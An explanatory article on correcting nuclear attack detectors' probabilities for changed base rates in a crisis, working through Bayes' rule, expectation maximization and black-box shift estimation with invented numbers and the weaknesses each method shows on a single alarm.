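# Label-Shift Correction for Nuclear Attack Detectors in a Crisis

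## What a nuclear attack detector reports and how its output depends on the base rate

Label-shift correction is a set of statistical methods for adjusting the output of a classifier (a program that sorts events into classes) when some classes become more or less common than they were in the data used to train it. In the standard example, a diagnostic program trained in an ordinary year gives misleading probabilities during an epidemic. A nuclear attack detector is any program that uses data from missile-warning sensors to estimate the probability that an event is part of a nuclear attack. It has the same problem, because its developers train it on one mix of attacks and harmless events, and an attack is more probable in a crisis than in peacetime. The detector's probabilities are then wrong even if every sensor works perfectly.

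Three methods are the most common in the literature. Expectation maximization and black-box shift estimation both estimate how common each class has become, while bias-corrected calibration corrects the detector's probabilities beforehand. All three assume that each kind of event still produces the same distribution of sensor readings.

### The warning chain

Most of the detailed public record on missile warning concerns the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor while it burns. Ground radars track the object later in its flight, and crews at warning centers judge whether an attack is in progress. Under Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the squadrons that run the sensors send their data to the Missile Warning Centers of US Space Command and to the command center of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command.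 Those centers give threat assessments to the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Prime Minister of Canada and other users.

The main satellite layer is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, it has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, plus sensors on host satellites in elongated orbits that can detect submarine launches from the North Pole region. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. Descriptions of the satellite layer written before then usually include that program, which dates from 1970, and are now out of date.

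Space Operations Command states that the infrared satellites' output cannot by itself provide unambiguous strategic warning, and it treats the satellites and the radars as separate systems that both help confirm an attack. Seeking confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. The practice appears in a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the command responsible for the country's nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) summarizes the instruction from a redacted copy. A later version may have replaced it, but its division of the work into detection, discrimination and notification is still useful. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion against noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination separates the events that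 threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not, and notification carries the result to the command centers. According to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never reduced to zero. It allows more false reports for short-range missiles in a war theater, where speed comes first, than for strategic warning, where it leaves little room for error.

People make the final assessment. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Cold War procedure in which the NORAD command director checked with sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference call. The director then told everyone on the call whether a launch threatened North America. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data.

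No public document describes a single program that turns all of this into one probability of nuclear attack. The detector discussed here is a simplified version of the chain, and the published software performs a narrower task.

### Machine learning in missile warning

The best-documented project is a filter for false missile tracks. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The filter classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false tracks and none of the real ones.

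That last result offers limited reassurance because the study may have included few real tracks. If its tracks had the same mix as the operational stream, only about 83 were real, and a filter that wrongly discards 3.5% of real events would have about a one-in-twenty chance of discarding none of them. The developers may well have included more real tracks, but Sodders gives no count.

*Ground Systems*, a web page by Northrop Grumman, which builds the filter, gives the reduction as 70% and says the filter was trained on archived real and false tracks from SBIRS. A company director told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, that developers add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear, and that the operator makes the decision on each doubtful track. The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations in early 2025, but it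 is unclear whether it did. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, announced in 2025 that new ground software for processing infrared data had entered operations, but did not mention machine learning. In November 2026, Agahi still treated the filter's success as an open question.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began a more ambitious project. It asked companies for software to combine satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that DIU wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. In its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for "confidence-scored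 alerts", which may go to an analyst or feed an automated workflow. It also favors bidders who can generate or use synthetic data.

Senior officials describe such tools as aids to human judgment. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, wants AI for sensing and analysis but rules out replacing humans in key decisions. He also says the integration of new technology is "not where we need to be yet". In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control is a sufficient safeguard if decision-makers come to depend on AI-generated assessments to interpret warnings.

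None of these documents mentions correcting a model's output for a change in how common attacks are. This is weak evidence about actual practice, since press releases and solicitations rarely include such detail and the operational software is not public. The solicitation does require companies to document their training and test data and the procedures that generated them. That would make a correction possible, because without this information a user cannot tell what share of attacks in the data a confidence score is based on.

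### Where the attack examples come from

Developers train a detector on source data, which are real or simulated events whose true class they know. Harmless examples are plentiful. They include every false track in the SBIRS archive, as well as test flights and space launches, many of which the launching country plans or announces in advance. The archive also holds some real attacks with conventional missiles. SBIRS and the older satellites gave warning of the Iranian strikes of April and October 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

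No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so the archive contains no examples of a real attack. Developers have to simulate attacks, perhaps starting from the recorded tracks of test missiles, and they can simulate as many as they like. With 99,000 harmless events on file, adding 1,000 simulated attacks makes attacks 1% of the source data, and adding 11,000 makes them 10%. Both are reasonable engineering choices, since a program needs a fair number of examples of each class. The choice directly affects the detector's output, even though neither percentage is based on how probable a nuclear attack is.

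### From sensor data to a probability

Let x be the sensor data from one event and y the event's true class, either attack or harmless. The signature of a class, written p(x|y), is the distribution of sensor data that events of that class produce. The likelihood ratio, p(x|attack) / p(x|harmless), is how many times more probable the observed data are if the event is an attack than if it is harmless.

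The base rate, or prior, is the probability of attack before anyone considers the sensor data on the present event. The posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and takes its simplest form in odds, where the odds of an event with probability P are P/(1 − P):

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The sensors supply only the likelihood ratio. In a trained detector, the prior odds come from the share of attacks in the source data.

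An example with invented numbers shows how much the probability of attack depends on the base rate. Suppose attacks made up 1% of the source data and the detector gives an event a 0.90 probability of being an attack. The odds of attack were 1 to 99 in the source data and are 9 to 1 in the output, so the likelihood ratio is 9 × 99 = 891, which is substantial evidence of an attack. But if only one event in a million is an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999 and the posterior odds are about 0.00089, or one attack for about every 1,100 harmless events that produce similar data. The probability of attack is then about 0.09%. If one event in a thousand is an attack, the same evidence gives a probability of 47%.

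The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, and for a likelihood ratio ten times smaller.

| Base rate of attack | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 891 | Posterior if the likelihood ratio is 89.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% |

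Moving one column to the right has almost the same effect as moving up one row. The formula multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, so a tenfold error in either one distorts the posterior odds by exactly the same amount. A perfect estimate of the base rate is therefore of limited use to a crew whose detector overstates the evidence tenfold.

The product form also explains why warning officers insist on radar confirmation. If the infrared and radar systems make errors independently given the true class of the event, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the infrared data give a ratio of 891 and the radar data a ratio of 1,000. Their product, 891,000, raises a base rate of one in a million to a posterior of 47%. If one cause can mislead both systems, multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence.

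A detector is calibrated if, among the events it gives probability p of being an attack, a share p are attacks. It can be calibrated on one stream of events but not on another. In the example, 90 of every 100 events with an output of 0.90 are attacks when the mix of events matches the source data. When one event in a thousand is an attack, 47 of every 100 events with that output are attacks, although the program has not changed.

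### Correcting the output for a known base rate

If the new base rate is known, no retraining is necessary. Write p for probabilities in the source data and q for probabilities in the crisis stream, meaning the unlabeled events that the detector receives during a crisis. By Bayes' rule, the detector's output for class i is

p(i|x) = p(x|i) p(i) / p(x)

and therefore the signature at the observed data is p(x|i) = p(i|x) p(x) / p(i). In the crisis stream the probability of class i is proportional to q(x|i) q(i). If the signatures have not changed, q(x|i) equals p(x|i), and substituting gives something proportional to p(i|x) p(x) q(i)/p(i). The factor p(x) is the same for every class, so it drops out when the results are scaled to sum to one:

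q(i|x) = [q(i)/p(i)] p(i|x) / Σⱼ [q(j)/p(j)] p(j|x)

The formula multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's new base rate to its old one, then renormalizes. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) uses this formula as the last step of its method, after estimating the new base rates from unlabeled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) points out that when the new rates are known from the start, the task reduces to the older and simpler problem of changing base rates.

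For the event above and a base rate of one in a thousand, the attack probability of 0.90 becomes 0.90 × (0.001/0.01) = 0.090, and the harmless probability of 0.10 becomes 0.10 × (0.999/0.99) = 0.101. Dividing 0.090 by their sum, 0.191, gives an attack probability of 47%, the same answer as the odds form.

With more than two classes, the formula needs a base rate for every class, not just for attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the source data contained 1% attacks, 9% harmless launches and 90% false tracks, and that the detector gives an event probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for the three classes. Now let the base rate of attack fall to 0.1%. If harmless launches fall to 0.9% of events and false tracks make up the rest, the corrected probability of attack is 82%. If false tracks stay at 90% and harmless launches rise to 9.9%, it is 45%. The attack base rate is the same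 in both cases, but the second has more harmless launches, which resemble an attack more than false tracks do.

The correction formula divides by each class's old base rate, so every class that can occur in the crisis must appear in the source data. Lipton and colleagues make this an explicit assumption of their method. This requirement is one reason developers cannot leave simulated attacks out of the source data.

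The base rate must also refer to the same unit as the detector's output. Intelligence staff are likely to estimate the chance of attack over a period, such as 1% in the coming week, but a detector that scores single events needs a rate per event. The Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential events a month is roughly 1,500 a week. If an attack would appear as one of those 1,500 events, a weekly chance of 1% means a base rate of about one in 150,000, and a likelihood ratio of 891 gives a posterior of 0.6%. An officer who mistakenly entered the weekly 1% would leave the detector's 90% unchanged. A real attack might produce many tracks at once, in which case the sensible unit is the whole group of launches, and the developers need to have trained the detector on groups.

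### Label shift and covariate shift

The derivation made one assumption about the world, that q(x|y) equals p(x|y). Under this assumption, called label shift, the classes may become more or less common, but each class's signature stays the same. Label shift is one of two standard assumptions about how new data may differ from old data, and Lipton and colleagues note that the problem has no solution without some assumption of this kind.

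The other assumption is covariate shift, under which the distribution of the sensor data p(x) changes but the probability of each class given the data, p(y|x), stays the same. The detector's probabilities then need no correction, and an output of 0.90 means a probability of 0.90 in both peacetime and a crisis. Whether to correct the output for an event therefore depends on which assumption holds, and the data on that event cannot show which one does.

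Lipton and colleagues explain the difference with a program that diagnoses pneumonia. Its developers train it on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease, and months later it finds pneumonia in 5% of a week's patients. During an outbreak, the disease still produces the same cough, but a patient with that cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before. Covariate shift assumes that this probability stays the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a program trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to miss doubtful cases.

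Which assumption to use depends on the direction of cause and effect, a point Lipton and colleagues take from 2012 work by Schölkopf and others. Label shift is the natural assumption when a program infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, because a change in how many people fall ill need not change the symptoms the disease causes. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when a program predicts an effect from its causes.

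A nuclear attack detector makes a diagnosis: it infers a launch from its effects, the infrared plume and the radar return. A given missile on a given trajectory burns equally brightly whether its launch was a surprise or was expected after a month of threats. By contrast, a model that forecasts an adversary's decision to attack from troop movements, alert levels and political statements uses some inputs that help cause the decision, so covariate shift is at least arguable for that model. A warning staff that used both kinds of model would have to adjust them by different rules.

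The causal argument is strongest for a narrowly defined physical event, such as the launch of one type of missile seen by one sensor. "Attack" is a much broader label that covers a single missile from a submarine as well as a salvo of hundreds from silos. Physics determines what each of these looks like, but the adversary chooses which to launch.

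## Re-estimating the base rate by expectation maximization

The correction formula gives the right probability of attack only if the user enters the right base rates, and in a crisis nobody knows them. Expectation maximization (EM) estimates them from the detector's outputs during the crisis, without labels, by assuming label shift. Under that assumption, if attacks become more common, so do events that look like attacks, and the size of the increase indicates the new base rate. The method can work well on hundreds of events with dozens from each class. But a warning crew may have to judge a single alarm among quiet events, and in that case EM can give any probability of attack from zero to one on the same evidence.

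### The algorithm

Most later work starts from the procedure that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed. The problem arose with satellite images, as Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, recall. They were sorting pixels into 11 kinds of land cover, and a program trained on one map did not suit the next because the shares of forest, city and farmland were different. The procedure has four steps:

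1. Take the source base rates as the first estimate.
2. Reweight every event's class probabilities with the correction formula, using the current estimate as the new base rates.
3. Average the reweighted probabilities over all N events. The averages are the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Let s count the passes and k the events, and write q⁽ˢ⁾(i|xₖ) for the reweighted probability from step 2. The next estimate is then

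q⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾(i) = (1/N) Σₖ q⁽ˢ⁾(i|xₖ)

This example uses five events with invented scores, from a detector whose source data contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. On the first pass, the estimate equals the source base rate, so reweighting leaves the detector's outputs unchanged and the first average is their mean.

| Base rate used | Event A | Event B | Event C | Event D | Event E | Average |
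|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (detector's output) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.370 |
| 37.0% | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.306 |
| 30.6% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.273 |
| 23.3% (final) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.233 |

The mean output of 37% is below 50%, so the second pass lowers every score, which lowers the average again. The reductions shrink with each pass, and the estimate settles at 23.3%. At that value, the average of the posteriors equals the base rate used to compute them, so another pass changes nothing. Event B, which the detector originally scored above 50%, ends at 31%.

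### Why the procedure finds the best-fitting base rate

Let q be the base rate of attack and Lₖ the likelihood ratio of event k. The probability of the data on event k is a mixture of the two signatures:

q p(xₖ|attack) + (1 − q) p(xₖ|harmless) = p(xₖ|harmless) [1 + q(Lₖ − 1)]

Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, calls a mixture "simple" when, as here, its components are known and only their weights are unknown. The factor p(xₖ|harmless) does not depend on q. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the product is

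ℓ(q) = constant + Σₖ log[1 + q(Lₖ − 1)]

This is the log-likelihood, which EM maximizes over q. EM doesn't require a model of the signatures, because each Lₖ can be calculated from the detector's output and the source base rate.

The slope of the curve is ℓ′(q) = Σₖ (Lₖ − 1)/[1 + q(Lₖ − 1)]. The second derivative is minus a sum of squares, which is never positive, so the curve is concave and cannot have a second, lower peak where the procedure might stop. Saerens and colleagues warned that such local peaks might occur, though they found none in their simulations. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that there are none for any number of classes, because the log-likelihood is always a sum of logarithms of linear functions. They also proved that the log-likelihood has an upper bound if every class has a nonzero share of the source data.

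With two classes, a little algebra shows what one pass of EM does:

new q − old q = [q(1 − q)/N] ℓ′(q)

Each EM pass moves the estimate q in the direction that increases the log-likelihood, by an amount proportional to the slope times q(1 − q). Since q(1 − q) is zero when q is 0 or 1, an estimate at either value never changes, whatever the data. Saerens and Decaestecker list this as a known defect. Starting from the source base rate avoids it, as long as the source data contain both classes. The same factor makes the steps very small near zero, so EM can be slow to reach a base rate of one in a million. Because the log-likelihood is concave, a standard optimizer can replace EM and will find the same maximum.

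### When the best fit is also the truth

The base rate that fits the data best can still be wrong. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that under label shift the estimate converges to the true base rates as the number of unlabeled events grows, if three conditions hold:

- Every class occurs in the source data.
- The detector is calibrated on the source data in a strong sense: among events that receive the same full list of class probabilities, each class occurs in the listed proportion.
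- No class's distribution of outputs is a weighted sum of the other classes' distributions. For a calibrated detector, this is equivalent to the confusion matrix having an inverse, if the matrix records the average probabilities that the detector assigns instead of its single best guesses.

The last condition is easy to meet with two classes, since it requires only that attacks and harmless events receive different outputs on the whole. With three classes, it can fail. Suppose half of all space launches produce the same detector outputs as attacks, and the other half produce the same outputs as false tracks. A stream of launches then produces the same outputs as an equal mix of attacks and false tracks, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. As for calibration, Garg and colleagues give a two-class example in which the error in the estimate is proportional to both the miscalibration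 and the size of the shift, so miscalibration that does little harm in peacetime could matter in a crisis.

The convergence result applies to very long streams, but Saerens and colleagues tested shorter ones. They used a network trained on equal numbers of two classes and test sets in which one class made up 20% of the events. With their largest training set, the average estimate of that share was 22.0% on test sets of 1,000 events and 22.7% on test sets of 100. They conclude that the size of the test set matters little. But even their smallest test sets contained 20 events of the rarer class, and averages over ten runs do not show how far off a single run can be.

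Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested the method much more widely. They drew training and test sets of 1,000 Reuters news stories each, with random class shares, and ran 129,500 two-class trials. Compared with counting the classifier's decisions, EM reduced the error in the base rates by an average of 43.5% for calibrated classifiers and increased it for uncalibrated ones. EM did worse with more classes, and even with calibration it increased the error by 12.7% with five classes and by 251% with 37. It also tended to push estimates toward the extremes, and with many classes it set many base rates to zero. Esuli and colleagues advise using it only with a calibrated classifier, a large shift and no more than about five classes.

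A detector that distinguished several kinds of attack from several kinds of harmless event would soon have more than five classes. Some of the decline may come from having few training stories per class, because the training sets stayed at 1,000 stories, or about 27 per class when there were 37 classes. The trials also provide little evidence about very rare classes. Because of how Esuli and colleagues drew the class shares, a topic made up less than 1% of a two-class test set in only about one trial in 200.

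### A single alarm

If we run EM on only the earlier invented event, with an output of 0.90 and a likelihood ratio of 891, the log-likelihood is log(1 + 890q) plus a constant. This rises with q up to q = 1, so the best-fitting base rate is 100% and the posterior is also 100%.

The odds of attack start at the source level of 1 to 99, and the detector's output raises them to 9 to 1. EM then uses that output as the base rate and applies the same likelihood ratio again, which gives 8,019 to 1, and then more than 7 million to 1. Each pass multiplies the odds by 891, as though another independent sensor had confirmed the alarm. An event with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 would also converge to certainty, but more slowly. Saerens and Decaestecker note that EM sometimes exaggerates its adjustments and ask whether stopping early would help. Here, the first reuse of the evidence already raises the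 probability to 99.99%.

The evidence for such a high base rate is weak, because a base rate of 100% makes the data only twice as probable as a base rate of 50% does. EM returns the base rate with the highest likelihood but doesn't measure how flat the likelihood curve is around it.

Now add quiet events. Let the window, meaning the stretch of the crisis stream that EM uses, contain N events. One has a ratio L and the others have ratios near 0. Then

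ℓ(q) = constant + log[1 + q(L − 1)] + (N − 1) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives

(L − 1)(1 − q) = (N − 1)[1 + q(L − 1)]

and therefore q = (L − N)/[N(L − 1)]. At the peak the posteriors must average to q. The quiet events contribute nothing, so the alarm's posterior is N times q:

posterior = (L − N)/(L − 1) if L is greater than N, and 0 otherwise

For an alarm with L = 891, the posterior is 89% with 100 events in the window, 44% with 500 and 0% with 1,000. At the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential events a month, or about nine an hour, the same sensor data on the alarm give a posterior of 99% with a one-hour window, 76% with a one-day window, 51% with a two-day window and 0% with any window longer than about four days.

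No window length is clearly correct. EM assumes one base rate for the whole window, so a long window mixes the crisis with the calmer days before it, while a short one contains few events. An analyst who chose the length after seeing the alarm could obtain almost any probability.

This can happen even if the quiet events' ratios are not exactly zero. The slope at q = 0 is the sum of (Lₖ − 1), so EM returns a base rate of zero whenever the average ratio in the window is 1 or less. Harmless events have an expected ratio of 1, because averaging p(x|attack)/p(x|harmless) over the harmless signature gives the total probability of the attack signature, which is 1. If nearly all harmless events have ratios close to 0, a few must have very large ones, and those few determine whether the estimate is above zero. *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models* (2024) shows that, for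 ratios with heavy tails, if a long stream has no events of the second class but the estimated share is above zero, then with high probability the largest ratio has passed a threshold. EM then acts much like an alarm that goes off when the most suspicious event's ratio passes a threshold, which is N in the simple case above.

To avoid needless corrections, Saerens and colleagues propose testing whether the new base rates differ significantly from the source rates, and leaving the outputs alone if they do not. With one alarm among 100 events, the best-fitting base rate is 0.89%, which is not significantly different from the source rate of 1%, so the detector's output of 90% is left unchanged. But the source rate was an engineering choice, and the data are only weak evidence against much lower rates. The data are only 3.7 times as probable at a base rate of 0.89% as at one in a million, where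 the alarm's posterior would be 0.09%.

### A prior distribution over the base rate

The usual fix is to specify in advance how probable each possible base rate is. For several classes, the standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a record of imaginary past events. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) adds these imaginary counts to the expected counts in each pass of EM, and notes that a uniform distribution gives the original method. The result is the single most probable base rate. This does not solve the problem of the single alarm. If the record adds B imaginary harmless events and no attacks, the posterior becomes (L − N − B)/(L − 1), the same as if the window were B events longer.

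Averaging over all possible base rates is better than picking one. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) takes this approach and separates the prevalence in the population from the share realized in a finite sample. In a window with one alarm, the crew wants to know whether the realized share of attacks is zero or 1/N.

With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution becomes a beta distribution, in which a counts imaginary attacks and b imaginary harmless events, with a mean base rate of a/(a + b). Averaging over it gives a simple result for one alarm among N − 1 quiet events:

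posterior odds = L × a/(b + N − 1)

The quiet events count as harmless in the record, and the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds implied by the record. The table compares EM with three prior distributions for L = 891, all with a = 1 and with b equal to 1, 999 or 999,999.

| Events in the window | EM alone | Uniform prior distribution | Mean of 1 in 1,000 | Mean of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
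| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 47% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 89% | 90% | 45% | 0.09% |
| 500 | 44% | 64% | 37% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 47% | 31% | 0.09% |

The estimate no longer jumps to certainty or zero, but it now depends largely on the choice of prior distribution. For a single event, only the prior's mean matters, and the calculation reduces to Bayes' rule with that mean as the base rate, so the crew still needs the base rate that EM was meant to supply. With a mean of one in a million, even 1,000 quiet events make no visible difference.

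The weight of the imaginary record also matters. A distribution with a = 0.001 and b = 0.999 has the same mean of one in 1,000, but it counts as one imaginary event instead of 1,000. With 100 events in the window, it gives 0.9% instead of 45%. There is no archive of nuclear attacks from which to set the mean or the weight, so both would have to come from judgment.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) presents a method that avoids that judgment by learning the prior distribution from the stream too, updating the imaginary counts together with the base rates. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it usually estimated the base rates more accurately than EM. It offers little for a single alarm, because a prior distribution learned from the stream contains no information from outside it. Hu and Barria also give a version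 that updates after every event, which would suit a warning center better than collecting events in batches. A constant sets the size of its steps, and large steps follow a change quickly but make the estimate less accurate. An analyst would have to choose this constant instead of a window length, with much the same effect.

### Incremental prior update

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces EM's repeated averaging with a single pass through the events in order of confidence. The method first assigns the events on which the classifier is most confident to their most probable classes and uses the resulting class shares as a starting estimate. The size of this first batch depends on the classifier's recall, the share of a class's events that it recognizes. If its recall for its worst class is 95%, the batch is the most confident 95%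 of events. The method then takes the remaining events from most to least confident, reweights each one with the current estimate, assigns it to a class and updates the shares. At the end it reweights all the events with the final shares and counts the classes again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each degree of shift, they drew 50 random sets of class shares. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the true and estimated ratios of new to old base rates. On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected calibration on 2,500 labeled images, the method's error was 0.00057 under moderate shift and 0.0021 under extreme shift, compared with 0.00123 and 0.0032 for EM. Without bias-corrected calibration, a method based on the confusion matrix generally did better than both the tested method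 and EM.

More accurate base rates did not always improve the classifier. Under extreme shift, correcting the outputs raised overall accuracy slightly but clearly lowered average recall across classes, because the corrected classifier missed more members of the rare classes. For a warning detector the rare class is attack, so this kind of error is a missed attack, which is the serious kind.

The incremental method still has the problem of the single alarm. Suppose again that there are 99 quiet events and one alarm with an output of 0.90, and that the first batch contains 95 events. If the detector is more than 90% sure that each quiet event is harmless, the alarm ranks last and no events in the batch count as attacks. The estimated base rate is then zero, so reweighting multiplies the alarm's probability by zero, and nothing later in the pass can raise it. If the detector is less than 90%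 sure about at least five of the quiet events, the alarm enters the first batch and counts as an attack. The final base rate is then one in 100, and the alarm's posterior is 90%.

The result here also depends on the window's length. If the alarm is in the first batch of a 500-event window, its posterior is 64%. Once the window exceeds about 890 events, the alarm's reweighted probability falls below one half, the last step classifies it as harmless, and the estimated base rate drops to zero, at almost the same window length as in EM. The method also adds a weakness, since the alarm's probability can switch between 0 and 90% depending on the detector's confidence about a few unrelated events.

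## Estimating the base rate from the detector's known error rates

Expectation maximization uses the detector's probabilities, so it needs a calibrated detector. Black-box shift estimation (BBSE) uses the detector's decisions instead, so it works even if the detector is badly calibrated. If the developers know how often the detector flags attacks and how often it flags harmless events, they can estimate the share of attacks in a crisis from the share of events it flags. However, the estimate is too noisy to measure very low base rates. With a false-positive rate of 1%, distinguishing a base rate of one in a thousand from zero takes about 45,000 events, or seven months of the potential missile events that the Space Force tracks.

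### From decisions to base rates

Let ŷ be the class that the detector assigns to an event. Lipton and colleagues start from the fact that ŷ depends on the true class only through the sensor data. If the signatures have not changed, each class therefore leads to each decision as often as it did in the source data, and q(ŷ=i|y=j) equals p(ŷ=i|y=j). Adding up over the true classes gives

q(ŷ=i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ=i|y=j) q(j)

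The left side is the share of the crisis stream that the detector assigns to class i, which anyone can count without labels. The probabilities p(ŷ=i|y=j) make up the confusion matrix, which the developers measure on labeled source events that they kept out of training. Only the base rates q(j) are unknown. There is one equation for each possible decision, so k classes give k equations in k unknowns, and in matrix form the solution is

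base rates = (confusion matrix)⁻¹ × output shares

If the matrix instead records how often each decision and true class occur together, the same calculation gives the weights q(j)/p(j) that the correction formula needs. Epidemiologists had derived the estimator for screening tests in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. They added a proof of how fast the error shrinks and applied the method to modern classifiers with very complex inputs.

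Like EM, BBSE assumes that the signatures have not changed and that every class in the crisis stream occurs in the source data. It also assumes that the confusion matrix has an inverse, which means that no two mixes of classes produce the same output shares.

The detector does not need to be calibrated. A detector that gives every flagged event a probability of 0.99, when only half are attacks, has the same confusion matrix as a calibrated detector that flags the same events. The equations use this matrix to correct for the detector's mistakes.

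According to Lipton and colleagues, the matrix typically has an inverse because a classifier assigns each label more often to members of its class than to members of any other. With four or more classes, this condition does not guarantee an inverse. In the following invented example, each row gives the detector's decisions for one true class.

| True class | Output: attack A | Output: attack B | Output: harmless C | Output: harmless D |
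|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Attack B | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Harmless C | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Harmless D | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

The detector gives each label most often to its own class. Yet an equal mix of the two attack classes produces 25% of each output, and so does an equal mix of the two harmless classes. BBSE therefore could not distinguish the first mix, which is all attacks, from the second, which contains none.

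The matrix also has no inverse if the detector never chooses one of the classes, which can happen when attacks are rare in the source data and hard to recognize. Lipton and colleagues suggest either merging classes or averaging the detector's probabilities instead of counting its decisions. Merging two types of attack would be harmless if the crew needed only their total, but merging attacks with space launches would hide the number the crew wants.

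### The two-class formula

With only attacks and harmless events, the equations reduce to

estimated attack share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, and it flags 57 of 1,000 events in a crisis. The estimated attack share is (0.057 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or 5%. The formula fails only if the detector flags attacks and harmless events at the same rate.

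If the true detection rate is lower than the developers think, the estimated base rate is too low by roughly the same proportion. An error in the false-positive rate shifts every low estimate by nearly the same amount, however small the true base rate, so it matters much more when attacks are rare.

Even with an estimated base rate, the correction formula needs a calibrated probability from the detector to judge a single event. A crew that distrusted the detector's probabilities could use only the fact that it had flagged the event, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01 = 95. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the posterior is then 8.7%, but it is the same for a doubtful alarm as for a very strong one.

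### A thousand events and no attacks

Suppose the same detector processes 1,000 events and none is an attack. It flags ten on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the share flagged has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. Dividing by 0.94 gives the standard error of the estimated base rate, about 0.33 percentage points.

The estimate is negative whenever the detector flags fewer than ten events, which happens in about 46% of such windows. The usual remedy is to replace negative values with zero, as Lipton and colleagues do before retraining a classifier with the estimated weights. But this raises the negative estimates without changing the others, so the average estimate becomes 0.13% when there are no attacks.

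The table shows what these fluctuations do to one strong alarm in the window, with the likelihood ratio of 891 used earlier.

| Events flagged out of 1,000 | Estimated base rate | Posterior for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.32%, set to 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 0.11% | 49% |
| 13 | 0.32% | 74% |
| 16 | 0.64% | 85% |

A single extra false alarm among 1,000 events can raise the posterior probability of an attack from 0 to 49%. About one in 20 windows without an attack has 16 or more flagged events.

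Adding events improves the estimate slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. Two standard errors equal one in a thousand when the window contains about 45,000 events. Reducing them to one in a million would take about 45 billion events, or more than half a million years at 6,500 events a month.

The size of the source data set also limits how small a base rate a crew can detect. If the developers measured the false-positive rate on 99,000 harmless events, a measurement off by two standard errors would shift the estimated base rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The crew therefore could not reliably distinguish base rates below about one in 1,500 from zero, however long it watched, even if the false-positive rate stayed the same in the crisis.

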